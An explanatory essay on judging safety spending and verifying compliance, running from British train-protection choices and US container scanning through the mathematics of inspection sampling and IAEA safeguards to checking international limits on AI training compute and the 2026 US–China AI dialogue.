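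By 1994 two pilot schemes had shown that ATP worked but was poor value for money. Evans puts the cost over 20 years at £482 million and the safety benefits at £57 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 0.12. Of the benefits, £25 million came from preventing deaths and injuries and £32 million from preventing damage and disruption. The appraisal valued each death prevented at £784,000, and it would have had to value casualties 18 times as highly for ATP to break even. The regulator advised the transport minister that ATP across the whole network was not reasonably practicable, and that other safety spending would probably save more lives for the money. The minister rejected network-wide ATP in March 1995, on the understanding that the railways would develop something simpler.

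The simpler system was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS). It uses pairs of radio loops on the track. The first pair, some distance before a red signal, triggers the brakes if the train passes over both loops too quickly. The second pair, at the signal, stops any train that goes past. TPWS doesn't measure the train's speed between the two pairs. In 1999 Railtrack, the private company that had taken over the tracks and signals, chose TPWS based on an estimate that it would prevent about 65% of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of ATP.

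Suppose ATP costs 100 units and prevents all of 100 accidents. TPWS then costs 20 units and prevents 65 accidents, or 0.31 units per accident. ATP costs an average of 1 unit per accident, about three times as much. But a railway that chooses ATP instead of TPWS spends another 80 units to prevent another 35 accidents, or 2.29 units each, which is more than seven times the TPWS figure. ATP's average cost is lower than this because it includes the 65 accidents that TPWS would also have prevented.

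A cost test should therefore compare each step with the one before it, rather than the whole programme with doing nothing. Buying the partial measure first also makes the complete one harder to justify later. A railway that has already paid for TPWS and then replaces it with ATP spends the full 100 units to prevent the remaining 35 accidents, or 2.86 units each.

There is some reason to doubt the 20% figure. Evans puts the eventual cost of TPWS at £550 million, more than the 1994 estimate for ATP. The two totals use different prices and discounting, so they aren't directly comparable, but if £550 million was a fifth of the cost of ATP, ATP would have cost £2.75 billion. The original estimates for both systems were probably too low. Evans thinks, with hindsight, that the 1994 figure for ATP was an underestimate, and Dyer, in *The future for UK train protection systems*, reports that TPWS had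 become substantially more complex and expensive by the time trials began in 1998.

TPWS did not pass an ordinary cost-benefit test either. Evans estimates its benefits at £99 million, a ratio of 0.18, using a value of £1.25 million per death prevented. Analysts used very different values at about this time:

| Value per death prevented | Prices | Use |
|---|---|---|
| £0.78 million | 1994 | Appraisal of ATP |
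| £2.65 million | 1997–98 | HSE's assessment of TPWS |
| £1.14 million | 2000 | Road schemes |
| £1.25 million | 2002 | Evans's appraisal of TPWS |
| £3.46 million | 2002–03 | Rail accidents with several deaths, or risks close to intolerable |

Even the highest of these would raise the ratio for TPWS to only about 0.37. The government avoided the question of whether TPWS was reasonably practicable by making it compulsory in the Railway Safety Regulations 1999. In effect, Parliament placed a much higher value on preventing these deaths than officials normally use.

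Riddington and colleagues, whose paper grew out of work for the later public inquiry, think a higher value is right because people especially dislike disasters and risks they cannot control, and a passenger can do nothing about a missed signal. Evans cites three British studies that asked people directly, and none found that a death should count for more simply because many others died in the same accident. One found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even after a very serious train crash. These studies are fairly good evidence against a special value for rail, and by 2002 HSE no longer encouraged one. They don't settle the matter, since a society may also want to avoid the fear and anger that follow a disaster, which a value per death leaves out.

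### What the averages hid

In 1997 an express from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven people died. The express carried ATP equipment from one of the pilot schemes, but the equipment was not in use. A fault had also led the operator to turn off the older warning system, which sounds an alarm in the cab. Better maintenance and operation of the equipment already on the train could have prevented the crash.

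In September 1999 the public inquiry into the crash heard that TPWS would not have prevented it. *New safety device 'would not have stopped rail crash'* (Clement, 1999) reports that ATP would have stopped the express hundreds of yards short of the freight train, whereas TPWS would have stopped it too late. The express was going too fast for TPWS, which could stop a train within the standard safety margin of 200 yards beyond the signal only at speeds up to 74 mph, and only if its brakes were good enough. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a train at 125 mph needs nearly three times the distance. Dyer notes that about a third of British rail mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph. Many trains also had weaker brakes than the calculation assumed.

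The 65% estimate may have been accurate, but it was an average over slow and fast lines. Passengers on the fastest trains could not tell from it that TPWS would protect them much less than other passengers. Someone choosing between the systems needed to know which accidents made up the other 35%.

About two weeks after that hearing, on 5 October 1999, a passenger train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles closer to London, and collided head-on with another. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350. A later joint inquiry into both crashes concluded that TPWS would have prevented this one. In October 2000, The Independent's *Inquiry team supports cheap rail safety system* had reported testimony to the inquiry that TPWS would have prevented neither crash, but the inquiry's final finding is better evidence than that earlier testimony.

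Ladbroke Grove also showed that the calculations for ATP had left out catastrophes. Evidence at the Southall inquiry suggested that ATP would have prevented 61 accidents between 1968 and 1994, in which 80 people died. That is about three deaths a year, so Ladbroke Grove alone killed about as many people as those accidents did in ten average years. British Rail had known in 1994 that such a crash was possible. The worst ATP-preventable accident on its record, at Paisley in 1979, had killed seven people, but British Rail wrote in its report that one could easily imagine a death toll ten times as high. It excluded catastrophes because it had no agreed way to put a figure on that possibility.

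Riddington and colleagues put them back in by simulating the line from Paddington to Didcot, west of London. For each of 25 years, they drew a random number of accidents based on how often drivers on the line passed red signals. They then drew a size for each accident from a distribution based on 480 accidents, of which 400 caused almost no harm and the 13 largest caused more than half of the total harm. They valued the casualties, compared the benefit of preventing them with the cost of ATP, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

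On the assumptions they thought most likely, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 48% of the runs. The median run showed a loss of £0.6 million, but the average was a gain of £10.8 million, because a few runs contained a disaster that ATP would have prevented. When the value placed on a life was raised from £2.5 million to £3.3 million, ATP paid for itself in 61% of the runs. On their least favourable assumptions, which included a value of £1 million per life and a heavier discount on future benefits, it did so in only 10%.

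Riddington and colleagues argue that traditional methods would miss this result because they give answers close to the median. That is doubtful, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis uses the average, which was positive. Their different answer comes more from including large accidents, valuing lives more highly and discounting the future less than from the simulation itself. But the simulation does show that ATP could come close to paying for itself on one busy line, even though it failed badly as a national programme. The railway could have installed ATP on only some lines, and the Clapham inquiry had already recommended starting with the busiest.

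### Families, the inquiry and what Britain built

At the Southall inquiry John Hendy, the barrister for the victims' families, accused the train company of putting "profit before safety". A year later, at the joint inquiry, he called TPWS "a second-rate, stop-gap system". He argued that a railway can't depend on drivers' vigilance because people make mistakes, and that existing technology would have saved the Southall passengers.

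Evans describes a traditional principle behind such objections, that railways and airlines should prevent every accident they know how to prevent. The principle has obvious moral force when the victims did nothing wrong, but it ignores cost, and therefore what else the money could be used for. Excluding trespassers and suicides, collisions and derailments caused about 8% of deaths on British railways between 2000 and 2009, while accidents at level crossings caused 39%. Money spent on crossings might have saved more people than money spent on ATP. However, the families could fairly reply that nobody had promised to spend the savings from cancelling ATP on level crossings.

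Level crossings also show that judging each site separately can leave a large total risk, even if the railway is right each time that an upgrade isn't worth the money. About 77% of British crossings are "passive", meaning that road users get no warning when a train is coming. Most are so quiet that the risk at any one of them justifies only minor improvements, yet together they accounted for an estimated 41% of deaths at level crossings in 2009.

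The joint inquiry, led by Professor John Uff and Lord Cullen, had to decide whether to continue with TPWS or abandon it for the European Train Control System (ETCS), a modern form of ATP. The inquiry's counsel, Ian Burnett, argued that stopping TPWS would put lives at risk because ETCS would take about a decade to introduce. He also said that ETCS would use up money and staff in a "grossly disproportionate way" on lines where trains did not yet exceed 75 mph. Passenger groups feared that companies which had just paid for TPWS would have little reason to hurry with ETCS. If companies waited until old signals and trains wore out, general installation of ETCS might be 30 years away.

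In their March 2001 report, Uff and Cullen supported TPWS as a stop-gap, despite considerable reservations about its effectiveness, and recommended an enhanced version, TPWS Plus, for fast lines if trials succeeded. They opposed extending British Rail's old ATP any further. To prevent the delay that passengers feared, they asked the government to require ETCS by law. According to Dyer, all trains running above 100 mph were to have it by 2010, while Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* gives 2008 as the date for the routes themselves.

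The inquiry also concluded that safety decisions should not rest on cost-benefit analysis alone. It accepted that any future ATP system would cost many times more than such an analysis could justify, but found a general consensus in favour of one. It held that some consequences are so abhorrent to the public that decision-makers have to reduce the risk whatever the cost. This reason differs from the upper limit in ALARP, which concerns how likely a person is to die. The public can refuse to accept another accident like Ladbroke Grove even when a passenger's risk is far below that limit.

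The railways finished installing TPWS in 2003 but did not follow the timetable for ETCS. An industry report in 2002 estimated that the accelerated ETCS programme would cost £75 million per life saved, more than 20 times the highest value in the table above. The figure was so high partly because TPWS was already going to remove most of the risk. The report also argued that the faster timetable would cause more deaths overall by pushing passengers onto the roads. Research that Evans published with a colleague in 2009 gives this argument little support, because it found that passengers switching to cars would have only a small effect for a safety measure similar to ATP.

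TPWS seems to have worked about as well as its supporters expected. The inquiry had predicted that it would cut the likelihood of deaths from passed signals by about two-thirds, and Hansard (2002) records an industry estimate that it could prevent over 80% of the risk that ATP could. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from RSSB, the industry's safety standards body, credits TPWS with a 60% cut in the risk from passed signals, speeding and collisions with buffers at the end of the line. TPWS covers only about 40% of the main-line network, but mostly at high-risk places such as junctions, so it covers a larger share of the risk than of the sites.

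By early 2012, about eight years after TPWS installation finished, Britain had not had a single fatal accident that ATP would have prevented. Suppose there had previously been one every two years, which is slightly more than the real rate. Without TPWS, we would expect four in eight years, and the chance of none would be about 2%. If TPWS prevented 65% of them, we would expect 1.4, and the chance of none would be about 25%. The clean record is good evidence that safety improved, but we can't tell from it whether TPWS prevents 65% of such accidents or 95%. TPWS also wasn't the only reason for the improvement. Drivers were already passing fewer red signals before it arrived, 596 in 1999/2000 compared with 771 in 1994/95, and the number had fallen to 288 by 2023/24.

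A train protection system can apply the brakes, but it cannot remove the risk that the wheels will slide. In October 2024 a train slid past its stopping point near Talerddig in Wales and hit an oncoming train in a fatal crash. Investigators found several failures in the equipment that drops sand on slippery rails, according to Newswav's *Final report released on cause of fatal Wales train crash*.

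The passenger groups were right about the delay. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR, 2021), which now regulates railway safety, said that TPWS had reduced the risk so much that installing ETCS purely for train protection was not reasonably practicable. It expected ETCS to arrive as old signalling wore out. RSSB describes a transition of at least 30 years that still lacks full funding. The inquiry found that cancelling TPWS would not have brought ETCS any sooner, so the delay does not prove that choosing TPWS was a mistake. But TPWS, which everyone described as temporary, has already lasted more than twenty years, partly because it succeeded.

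Other countries with similar numbers made different choices. In 2009 some form of automatic train protection covered 99% of track in the Netherlands, 90% in Germany and 47% in France, compared with 4% in the United Kingdom. The French railways had put it on their busiest lines, so that 47% carried a much larger share of the traffic. The United States rejected its version for years as poor value, until a crash in California killed 25 people in 2008. Congress then made it compulsory on most of the main network, despite an official estimate that the safety benefits were worth only 5% of the cost.

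### Scanning every shipping container

About 12 million shipping containers enter American ports each year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials worried that terrorists might hide a nuclear weapon in one. Customs and Border Protection scans every arriving container for radiation. It also selects about 5% of sea containers as high risk and examines them with X-rays or gamma rays. If an image shows something that looks dangerous or doesn't match the declared cargo, officers open the container.

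In 2007 Congress demanded much more than that. It required every container to be scanned for radiation and imaged before being loaded onto a ship bound for the United States. The law set a deadline of 2012, but by 2016 the government had extended it three times, to 2018. In 2016 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of policies for Congress, compared ways of meeting the mandate with some cheaper alternatives in *Scanning and Imaging Shipping Containers Overseas*.

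| Approach | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Image about 5% of containers, at American ports (the system in use) | $1.3 billion |
| Image about 10%, at American ports | $1–2 billion more |
| Image 99.7%, at the 32 busiest American ports | $4–7 billion more |
| Image all, at all 74 American ports | $4–8 billion more |
| Scan and image all, at 121 foreign ports | $12–22 billion |
| Scan and image all, at 453 foreign ports | $22–32 billion |

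The option with 121 foreign ports would still provide full coverage, because those ports load 97% of the containers and shippers would have to send the other 3% through them for customs to scan. It saves about $10 billion by avoiding equipment at 332 small ports, but causes shippers some inconvenience.

On the railways, each further accident prevented cost more than the last. At American ports, the cost of imaging each extra container would fall as coverage grew. Going from 5% to 10% would cost $1–2 billion, while going from 5% to 100% would cost $4–8 billion, about four times the money for nineteen times as many extra containers. Stopping at 10% therefore has to be justified by the remaining containers carrying much less risk, rather than by rising costs. If the 5% that customs selects held half of the total risk, for example, each of them would be 19 times as risky as an average container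 from the rest. If the selection were no better than chance, the two groups would be equally risky.

The strongest justification for the mandate is that a scan abroad might find a weapon that could otherwise explode in an American port before anyone there examined the container. Scanning every container also removes the need to guess which ones are dangerous, which matters if smugglers learn to make theirs look harmless. It would turn up more ordinary contraband too.

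The cheaper option for moving the work abroad would also cost roughly $7–14 billion more over ten years than imaging nearly everything at the busiest American ports. It would need the cooperation of many foreign governments and port operators, some of which might refuse. Other countries might demand the same treatment for American exports, which CBO estimates could roughly double the total cost.

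Even if the mandate to scan 100% of containers were carried out perfectly, smugglers could still use trucks, trains, tunnels, private yachts or aircraft, and these routes would become more attractive as containers became harder to use. CBO therefore could not say how much any of the options would reduce nuclear smuggling, and nobody knows what share of the risk the mandate covers.

### The information the decisions needed

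The railway calculation relied on three things. The first was decades of records of passed signals, crashes and deaths. The second was a good understanding of the hazard, which let engineers work out from a train's speed and brakes which crashes each system would prevent. The third was a cheaper alternative with an estimated price and effect, which was needed to calculate the cost of the next step. Even then, the cost estimates were poor and the appraisal of ATP left out the worst accidents.

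The container decision had a known hazard and several priced alternatives, but no comparable record of losses. An analyst can still calculate how much the spending would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose that a nuclear explosion in a port would do $1 trillion of damage. Spending another $10 billion over ten years would then be worthwhile if it cut the chance of an explosion in that period by at least one percentage point. People can debate whether the spending would achieve that reduction, but the answer still depends on a probability that can't be estimated from accident records.

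## What can inspectors conclude from checking only a sample?

Inspectors can calculate how likely they would be to find a bomb hidden in a shipping container, even though nobody can tell from accident records how likely someone is to hide one. The detection probability is the chance that an inspection finds at least one violation, assuming there is a violation of a stated size. Nuclear inspectors plan their work around this probability, and it helps explain why people disagree about whether governments could check compliance with an agreement on AI.

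### The chance of finding at least one violation

Suppose that r items out of N break a rule, and an inspector checks n items chosen at random. Let C(N, n) stand for the number of different groups of n items that the inspector could choose from N. Of these groups, C(N − r, n) contain no violations. Every group is equally likely, so the chance of missing all the violations is C(N − r, n) divided by C(N, n), and:

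detection probability = 1 − C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

If an inspector checks 40 of 200 items at random, a single violation has a 160/200 chance of going unchecked, so the inspector finds it 20% of the time. With two violations, the chance of missing both is 160/200 × 159/199, or about 64%. With ten, the chance of missing all of them is 160/200 × 159/199 × ... × 151/191, or about 10%, so the inspector finds at least one about 90% of the time.

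| Violations among 200 items | Chance that a sample of 40 finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 99% |

Sampling therefore suits violations that have to involve many items, such as a company underpaying most of its workers. It works badly when one item is enough for a violation, such as a bomb in one container. To have a 90% chance of finding a single violation among 200 items, an inspector would have to check 180 of them.

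When violations are common, the size of the whole collection has little effect on the chance of finding one. If 5% of the items are violations, a sample of 40 has a 90% chance of including one among 200 items and an 87% chance among 20,000. A small sample is therefore enough to look for a common violation even in a huge collection, but an inspector looking for a single bad item has to check more items as the collection grows.

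A clean sample puts a likely upper limit on the number of violations, much as the rule of three does for clean tests of a model. If none of the 40 items breaks the rule, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 13 of the 200 do. The probability that the site is honest is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the inspector knew beforehand. If the site was equally likely to have ten violations or none, a clean sample lowers the chance of cheating from 50% to about 9%. If the chance of cheating was 1% beforehand, it falls to about 0.1%.

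### How nuclear inspectors choose their samples

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Each country declares what material it has and where, and inspectors compare a sample of the items with the declaration. To plan the samples, the agency has to decide how large a diversion it needs to catch, and how quickly.

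The size is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough low-enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power stations, to contain 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for weapons. The agency's timeliness goals reflect how long a country would need to turn each material into a weapon. The goals are about one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

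Inspectors sort the items, such as cylinders of nuclear material, into groups of similar size and composition and draw a random sample from each group. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes how inspectors may use up to three measurement methods in a group. An item fails if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. With a rough method whose standard deviation is 15%, a cylinder usually has to be missing nearly half its contents to fail. With a precise method whose standard deviation is 0.1%, a loss of about 0.3% is enough, but inspectors can use that method on only a few cylinders.

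A country that wants to cheat can take a lot from a few items or a little from many. If it empties a few, an inspector who measures one will notice, but the sample may not include any of them. If it takes a little from many, the sample will probably include some of them, but the measurements may not be precise enough to show the loss. The agency calculates the detection probability for a range of such plans and reports the lowest, because it assumes the country would choose the plan least likely to be detected.

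Bevill and colleagues work through an invented but realistic example of an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders, of which inspectors measure 137. The cheater's best plan is to almost empty one enriched cylinder, which supplies about 80% of a significant quantity, and take the rest from depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of choosing that one. They also have a 2.6% chance of noticing the missing depleted uranium, so the combined chance of detection is only 11.2%. Taking the full amount from enriched cylinders alone would require tampering with at least two and raise the chance of detection to about 16%.

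These calculations cover only the removal of the material. The country would still have to enrich it to weapons grade in secret, which other inspections or foreign intelligence services might discover. But the example shows that a sample that looks adequate can still leave a cheat with a good chance of escaping detection when one or two items supply most of what the cheat needs.

The formula also assumes that the inspectors know about all N items. A secret plant cannot appear in the sample. If inspectors measured all 1,800 cylinders precisely, they would almost certainly notice a missing significant quantity, but they would be no more likely to find a secret plant elsewhere. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large undeclared weapons programme while the IAEA regularly checked its declared material.

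The agency responded by asking countries for more information and access to more places, under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. It also changed how it allocates its work. Its older rules treated similar plants alike wherever they were, so much of the effort went to countries with large civilian industries, such as Japan and Canada. The agency now also considers each state as a whole, works out how that state could obtain material for a bomb, and concentrates on the most plausible routes. This is a better use of a limited budget if the agency judges those routes well. Some governments, including Russia's, object that this approach gives the agency too much discretion and could lead to unequal treatment.

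### When the risk of getting caught is enough

The IAEA aims to deter diversion as well as detect it, and a low detection probability can still deter. If a violator weighs the expected loss from getting caught against the expected gain from escaping, inspections deter when:

detection probability × penalty > (1 − detection probability) × gain

At the enrichment plant's 11.2%, the penalty must be about eight times the gain. At 20% it must be more than four times the gain, and at 90% one-eighth is enough. A government can therefore make up for a small sample with a severe penalty, up to a point.

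The penalty in the formula has to allow for the chance that nobody imposes it. The IAEA can't punish a country itself, so it reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do. If the council acted on only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to be four times as severe to deter countries equally well. The formula also stops being useful if the gain is enormous. A government that expected a secret AI project to give it a permanent military lead might accept almost any penalty, or expect nobody to be strong enough to impose one.

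Inspectors have more chances to find a violation that continues for a long time. If they draw a fresh random sample each year and have a 20% chance of finding the violation each time, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years.

Inspections should be unpredictable because a violator who knows the sample can avoid it. A company that knows which 40 of its 200 sites the inspectors will visit can break the rules at the other 160 without risk. Similarly, if inspectors visit four times a year on known dates, three months apart, a company can fit a six-week violation between two visits and escape detection if it leaves no trace. Four visits on random dates have about a 39% chance of catching the same violation. Inspectors can still visit suspicious sites more often, as long as every site has some chance of a visit and nobody outside the inspectorate knows the sites or dates in advance.

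### The 1963 test ban and "effective verification"

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments that record earthquakes could not always distinguish an underground explosion from a natural tremor, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors. Each inspection would also have been an opportunity to spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. According to an essay on AI monitoring in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and foreign policy, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

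Suppose there were 70 suspicious tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. The real number was different, and inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious ones. Seven inspections would have a 10% chance of catching a single secret test and a 42% chance of catching at least one of five. With three inspections, those chances would fall to 4% and 20%. The difference between the two offers therefore mattered, but even the American offer of seven would have left a good chance of missing several tests.

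The two governments did not agree on a number, on inspection procedures or on the wording of the treaty. Later that year they signed a partial treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water because each side could detect these without entering the other's territory. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and both countries continued to carry them out.

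American officials later set a more explicit standard for how much uncertainty to accept. In 1988 the Senate was considering a treaty with the Soviet Union to eliminate medium-range missiles. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard of "effective verification" doesn't require inspectors to catch every violation. For example, if fifty hidden missiles would matter but one would not, inspectors might check only 40 of 200 possible hiding places. They may well miss a single missile, but they would almost certainly find at least one of fifty, unless the Soviet Union had put them all in a few places.

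The standard has two weaknesses. A government that badly wants a treaty can call a violation insignificant just because its inspectors would miss it, and a small violation may still matter as evidence that the other side is preparing a larger one. But to apply the standard, negotiators must state how large a breach would be dangerous, how soon they would detect it and what they could do in the time left, and an agreement on AI would need answers to the same questions.

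### What an AI agreement would have to check

Proposed agreements range from modest to very strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous kinds of AI research. The War on the Rocks essay considers a looser arrangement, in which each country remains free to carry out training runs above a certain amount of computation but declares them in advance and lets monitors follow them.

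Both would rely heavily on counting specialised AI chips. A large group of chips needs a building, cooling and a lot of electricity, whereas data and algorithms fit on a small disk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that drew on 18 interviews with experts, adapts the IAEA's approach to chips. Countries or companies would declare their large data centres and how they use them, and inspectors would check that the declarations were correct and complete.

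A violator could then cheat in four ways. It could lie about what a declared data centre did, or declare something forbidden and hope nobody noticed. It could use part of a declared data centre for an unreported training run. Or it could build a data centre that it never declared, the AI equivalent of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle check for all four kinds of cheating, so one layer might catch what another missed.

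| Layer | How it would work | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their work for confidential checks | Work on chips that the owner or supplier has tampered with, or on older chips without the features |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Forbidden work disguised as permitted work |
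| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors repeat parts of the declared work | Small runs within the margin of error, or data designed to fool the partial check |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations privately | Projects with few, loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Well-hidden projects; other countries may also doubt the evidence |

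The last three need no new technology, and governments have used them for decades. The hardware layers are much less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round them until researchers make substantial progress, and many of the devices don't exist yet. Some AI chips already have security features meant to let an outsider run a test on a model without seeing the model itself. The British AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. But a government trying to cheat would be a much harder test than a friendly pilot, and Baker and colleagues think existing versions of these features are probably hackable.

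Extra layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one will catch it 87.5% of the time. If the same hacked chip supplies the evidence for all three, the chance of catching the violation may stay at 50%.

More checks on declared data centres also don't help much against hidden ones. As Baker and colleagues note, a violator will usually choose the kind of cheating that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would detect misuse of a declared data centre 95% of the time but find a hidden one only 10% of the time, the overall chance of catching a violator is about 10%. This is a simplification, because a hidden data centre may cost more and take longer to build, and a violator might instead combine small violations of several kinds. Still, inspectors shouldn't spend their whole budget on the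 places that are easiest to visit.

### How many sites or chips a breach would need

Baker and colleagues focus on uses of computing that need thousands of advanced chips for several months. Suppose countries declare 200 data centres with 5,000 chips each, a million chips in total, and a dangerous training run needs 5,000 chips for three months. Inspectors visit 40 of the data centres, and a visit always reveals a large violation if there is one.

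If the violator uses every chip in one data centre, the inspectors have a 20% chance of choosing it. If the run is spread over ten data centres, with 500 chips in each, they have a 90% chance of visiting at least one. If the run is spread over all 200, every data centre they visit will be involved, but only 25 of its 5,000 chips (0.5%) will be used for the run, which a power meter could easily miss. The violator faces much the same choice as a country that can take a lot of uranium from one cylinder or a little from many.

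Inspectors can do much better by sampling chips instead of data centres. The forbidden run uses 0.5% of the million chips, however the violator spreads them across sites. If each chip kept a record that its owner couldn't alter, inspectors could check 600 random chips and have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. Sampling works well when a breach has to involve many items, and a breach that needs only one site may need thousands of chips. This is a strong argument for developing secure chips, but inspectors can sample only the chips they know about.

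Sampling training runs is less promising, since one forbidden run may be enough to defeat the purpose of the checks. If countries declared 200 runs and inspectors checked 40 at random, they would catch a single false declaration 20% of the time. Inspectors would do better to check all the largest runs and sample the smaller ones, looking for pieces of a large run that somebody had declared separately.

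A hidden data centre is a single violation outside the sample, so inspectors have to look for it in other ways. They could use satellite images, electricity records or intelligence, or keep a register of chips from the factory onwards and check that none have disappeared. A data centre with 5,000 chips might use less than 10 megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial site. One with hundreds of thousands of chips would need hundreds of megawatts and be much harder to hide. Baker and colleagues note that frontier training was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so an agreement that covered only the largest runs would be considerably easier to check.

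That advantage may not last. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to train a model of a given ability. If the dangerous run needed 1,250 chips instead of 5,000, inspectors would have to sample about 2,400 chips instead of 600 to have the same 95% chance, and a hidden site would be a quarter of the size. Baker and colleagues therefore don't expect verification to keep any given capability out of reach indefinitely. But verification could give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before they spread.

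Inspectors also need to find violations in time. An inspector who discovers a three-month training run a year later may have proof of a violation, but the violator already has the model and can copy it. Under the American standard, this would count as effective verification only if the other side could still deny the violator the benefit. Small breaches can also be dangerous. A stolen or secretly trained model may need far fewer chips to run than it needed to train, and some of the research that Scher and colleagues want to ban might need few chips.

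Even perfect verification would show only that everyone had stayed within the limit on computing power for training. A model trained below that limit might still be dangerous, so governments would have to establish separately that the limit was low enough.

### Does it make sense to agree on what nobody can verify?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, rejected an agreement with China to restrain AI in September 2026. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted AI with the Cold War, when the United States could check Soviet commitments, and said that China had already rejected slowing down. He had been more open to talks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said that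 common interests were worth exploring, though he expected limited results.

Sacks is largely right about strict limits on AI training today. Harack, Trager and colleagues are optimistic about verification in *Verification for International AI Governance*, but they agree that countries could not now verify rules on what data centres compute. They think this would become possible with about five years of serious effort. Countries would have to install special hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trusted to run confidential checks. Their forecast is more persuasive because it rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But nobody has tested the equipment it depends on against a determined government.

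The Cold War comparison also gives Sacks less support than he suggests. In 1963 the United States could not reliably verify a ban on underground tests, and the two sides agreed to ban the tests they could detect. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles later made further treaties possible. Governments' ability to verify agreements depends partly on how much they have spent on developing it, so being unable to verify an agreement now is also a reason to develop better methods.

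How much verification an agreement needs depends on what it asks countries to give up. If the United States stopped training large models and China secretly continued, the United States could fall behind. If both countries only had to declare their largest runs, an undetected Chinese run would leave the United States about where it would have been without an agreement, because its own work would have continued. The United States would have revealed some information and might have become complacent, but these disadvantages are much smaller than those of stopping alone.

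The War on the Rocks essay examines limited monitoring meant to warn each country of what the other is doing. Companies would keep records that they couldn't secretly change, and a joint office would compare them with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The essay assumes that both countries expect development to continue and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

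Monitoring could also reveal too much. Records of when chips are busy might show how often a company runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power for a war. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about seven inspections a year, and an AI monitor might collect data every day. Better AI would help inspectors find violations, but also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. The essay therefore argues for systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country confirm what the inspectors took away, though it accepts that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

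### The American–Chinese dialogue in late 2026

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in May 2026 to pursue talks on AI, but Associated Press reported little progress by mid-September. The two countries then held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi visited the White House later that month, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries also agreed on a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other.

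A second article in War on the Rocks (2026) notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and don't restrict what either country may develop. It compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Such measures can prevent misunderstandings, and President Obama used the same system in 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election. But they are also easy to abandon, and in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement of this kind. An incident channel depends on each government choosing to report its own problems, so silence could mean that nothing has happened or that one side is hiding something.

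On 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges about how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements from the meeting did not mention this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

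A promise that officers will review a machine's recommendations before approving them would be very hard to monitor. An inspector can count missiles or chips, but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a recommendation or just pressed a button to approve it. Harack and colleagues think that rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years of serious work. The promise may still be useful if both governments want to keep it, since neither gains from a war that a machine started by mistake.

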